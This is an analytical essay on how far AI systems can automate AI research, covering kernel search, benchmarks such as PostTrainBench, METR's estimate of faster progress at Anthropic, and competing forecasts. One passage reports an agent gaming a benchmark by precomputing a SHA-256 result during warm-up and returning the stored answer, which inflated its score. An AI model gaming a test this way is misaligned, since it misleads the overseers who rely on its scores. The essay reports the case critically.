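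Such work is close to ideal for search. Clark expects AI to automate much more than this, but warns that kernel design is unusually easy to automate because its results are easy to verify.

### Training changes tested on small models

A faster kernel gives the same answer in less time, but a new training method produces a different model, and researchers have to test whether it is better. They can save compute by trying the method on a small model first.

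Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. According to Clark, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. The 52-fold speed-up is not directly comparable to AlphaEvolve's 23%, because AlphaEvolve had to beat a rule that Google's experts had already tuned, while Anthropic's test starts with a program that leaves a lot of room for improvement.

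Agents did less well when they had to improve a model's answers instead of a program's speed. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small open model and tries to raise its score on a benchmark by training it further. Clark reports that the best agents reached 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for versions of the same models trained by human researchers at leading companies. That was a demanding comparison, and the agents of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

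The larger problem is that a result on a small model may not hold on a large one. Suppose a change reduces the computing needed to reach a given quality by 12% on a small model, but the saving shrinks by four percentage points each time the training run becomes ten times as large. The saving is gone when the run is 1,000 times as large, and at 10,000 times the change increases the computing needed by 4%. A search that tested only small models would rank this change above one that saved 5% at every size.

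Tests at several sizes can catch this. A loop might try 10,000 changes for $10 each, repeat the best 100 for $1,000 each, and then repeat the best ten for $100,000 each. That would cost $1.2 million in total, whereas running every change at the largest of these sizes would cost $1 billion. But no company can afford to use its biggest training runs to evaluate changes this way. At $100 million a run, the 750 trials in the earlier example of a weak model with a good evaluator would cost $75 billion. So a search can propose changes for a leading model, but someone has to decide which ones to trust before there is direct evidence.

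Clark describes a case in which an Anthropic researcher gave a team of agents a direction to explore in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that is hard for people to check. The agents tried ideas on their own and beat a baseline that Anthropic's researchers had designed, but their techniques did not yet work at the larger scale of a production model.

A change meant to improve one skill can also improve others. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Tülu 3 models, recalls that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also made the models better at mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached through gradual optimization. This seems a little too strong, because a search loop that scored every candidate on a wide range of tests could have detected the same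 effect, though one that scored only instruction following would have missed it.

### How agents do when there is a score

*Beyond Final Scores* tested what long-running agents do with AI research tasks that have an evaluator. Each of its 36 tasks came with a working but deliberately poor starting program and an expert's solution, and allowed two to 12 hours to improve the program. Some tasks involved training models, others speeding up systems or writing code for graphics chips. Seven leading models of mid-2026 attempted each task three times, and an automatic check scored the final program from 0 to 1.

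The paper concludes that the agents were more like "engineering optimizers" than autonomous researchers. They usually produced working improvements, and Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the seven, had an average score of 0.739. But the researchers examined the best of three solutions for each model and task, 252 in all, and judged only three to be new approaches. Most of the others adapted or combined known techniques. Most human engineering does too, and the scoring gave no credit for originality, so the low count shouldn't weigh heavily against the agents. It suggests that they and evolutionary search were good at the same kind of work.

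One experiment in the paper bears directly on what evolutionary search loses by not keeping the reasoning behind its programs. About halfway through a run, the researchers had two agents continue from the same program. One kept everything it had learned, and the other started without the earlier context, notes or code comments, much like a model call in evolutionary search that is given only a good program. The researchers then compared the next version each agent produced.

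Six of the seven models did better with their memory, by between 0.036 and 0.145 points on average. The seventh did slightly worse. Opus 4.7 had the smallest of the six gains, perhaps because it can find a good next step without its memory. Forgetting therefore seems to do a strong model little harm at any single step. The researchers compared only the first new version after the restart, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm forgetting does over many steps.

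The agents also lost progress they had already made. DeepSeek V4 Pro's final programs kept only about 80% of the best score it had reached during a run, because later changes made them worse. Search loops avoid this by keeping the best programs in an archive. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the standing instructions and automatic prompts of an agent that used another model, LongCat-2.0, over four rounds on three tasks. The rules it arrived at included restoring the best version before finishing and trying a larger change when progress stalled.

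These new instructions are a small example of AI improving the way AI does research. They raised average scores by 0.12 on the three tasks, by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, and by 0.03 when GPT-5.5 used them. They produced no clear gain on other types of task, for which the search had no scores.

Agents can also carry bad habits from one task to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro applied a lesson from an earlier task, which it called "semantic mocking", to a task about SHA-256, a standard function that turns data into a short fingerprint. Its program computed the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.620, although the function was no faster. If agents pass on such lessons while improving the next generation of AI, a flaw in one evaluator could affect work on many other tasks.

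### Work that nobody can score cheaply

Search could be used for much more AI research if models could write their own evaluators. So far, METR's staff have found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. In the same tests, Newsroom America reports, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judging what makes a piece of work good, and someone has to make that judgment before a search loop can start.

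Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also found that models fell short when it tried to automate its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks the group does regularly, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and held the models to the standard they expect of people. They argue that ordinary benchmarks overstate what models can do, partly because such benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65% on average.

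In November, Hong and colleagues reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard. They included the two top models on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a model can lead on work that is easy to score and still fall short on the group's everyday tasks. The gap may not last. Hong and colleagues recall that Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had earlier tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed at all of his tasks. He still forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

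A search loop could easily prompt a model for a hundred research plans, but it would need a way to measure whether the later ones were better than the first.

A mistaken score would matter most in safety. Clark points out that errors can build up if each AI system helps to train the next. If an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate and that accuracy multiplies over generations, overall accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. An evaluator that caught the errors in each generation would prevent this, as it does in a search. But researchers have no reliable test for hidden aims, so a loop that speeds up training could pass on errors that nobody can score.

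### Signs that AI progress is speeding up

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing for training did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

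Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times the earlier pace, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Different choices of analysis gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.3 times by the same calculation.

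Outsiders can't do much to narrow this range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers.

Even so, this speed-up is much larger than AlphaEvolve's kernels could have produced. The estimate is weak evidence for search in particular, because it includes every kind of AI help, such as coding agents that write and run experiments under a researcher's direction. It also concerns progress on tasks with clear answers. If AI improves models mainly at tasks programs can check, the measured pace could double while progress on choosing research directions hardly changed.

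### What the forecasts depend on

In May 2026, Clark forecast that AI research without human involvement would probably arrive by the end of 2028. His forecast does not depend on AI having brilliant ideas, and his strongest reason is that the field rarely requires them. Researchers occasionally invent something like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Usually, they take a system that works, make it larger, see what breaks and fix it. They also run many variations of existing experiments, which an AI system can do too. Clark thought at the time that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but the proofs of October and November 2026 make that limit look less certain, at least in mathematics.

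Lambert argued in spring 2025 that AI research is too messy for this kind of automation to lead to explosive progress. In his view, researchers look through data, build intuitions and start large experiments on a hunch, while agents use quick trial and error to improve narrow measures, such as a model's error rate or a benchmark score. He thought this could make a model slightly better but would not have led anyone to train GPT-3. He also expected companies to spend their limited computing power on fairly safe improvements to the next model instead of letting AI researchers use it as they choose.

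Lambert thought that progress was too closely tied to growth in computing to feed on itself, and he expected no obvious acceleration. METR found an acceleration that growth in computing did not explain, which counts against this part of his view. But Lambert also expected AI to become extremely efficient at tasks people already know how to score, and METR's estimate is about such tasks.

A comment under Lambert's post makes a different objection. Lambert was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI that fully automates research engineering makes AI research about five times as fast. The commenter thinks three times is more likely. The scenario's larger speed-ups, of 25 times and more, come only after AI beats the best people at all of research, including the messy parts. If that happens, the messiness of research is no longer a reason to expect humans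 to keep doing part of it. The disagreement is then about how long AI takes to go from excellent engineer to excellent researcher.

When AlphaEvolve was announced in May 2025, readers drew opposite conclusions from its results. Some saw a sign of general ability, since one system had improved kernels, circuits and results on open mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for years. Others replied that these problems all have easily verified answers and reward a persistent search through combinations of known ideas. These sceptics thought new concepts that mathematicians went on to use would be a better sign of generality. They seem right about what AlphaEvolve did. But if Clark is right about AI research, a system could speed it up a great deal without that kind of generality.

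The argument about kernels also applies to research as a whole. In what Toner and colleagues call the Amdahl's law model, after a rule from computer science, the parts that AI can't automate hold back the total. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of research with a cheap evaluator | Speed-up if that share becomes 10 times as fast | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
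|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same, which is unlikely. Researchers could replace some of their careful thinking with cheap experiments, which would make the gain larger. Further progress might also need new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, which Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie. The workshop's participants could not agree on which of these patterns to expect, and each side could explain away most of the evidence. When AI does a task badly, one side sees a lasting bottleneck and the other sees a temporary problem with the tools.

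Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could help settle this by reporting how they divide computing between experiments designed by people and those designed by AI, and whether researchers keep moving on to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. The division of computing would show how far managers trust AI to choose what to test. Companies already have much of this information, but they have commercial reasons to keep it private.
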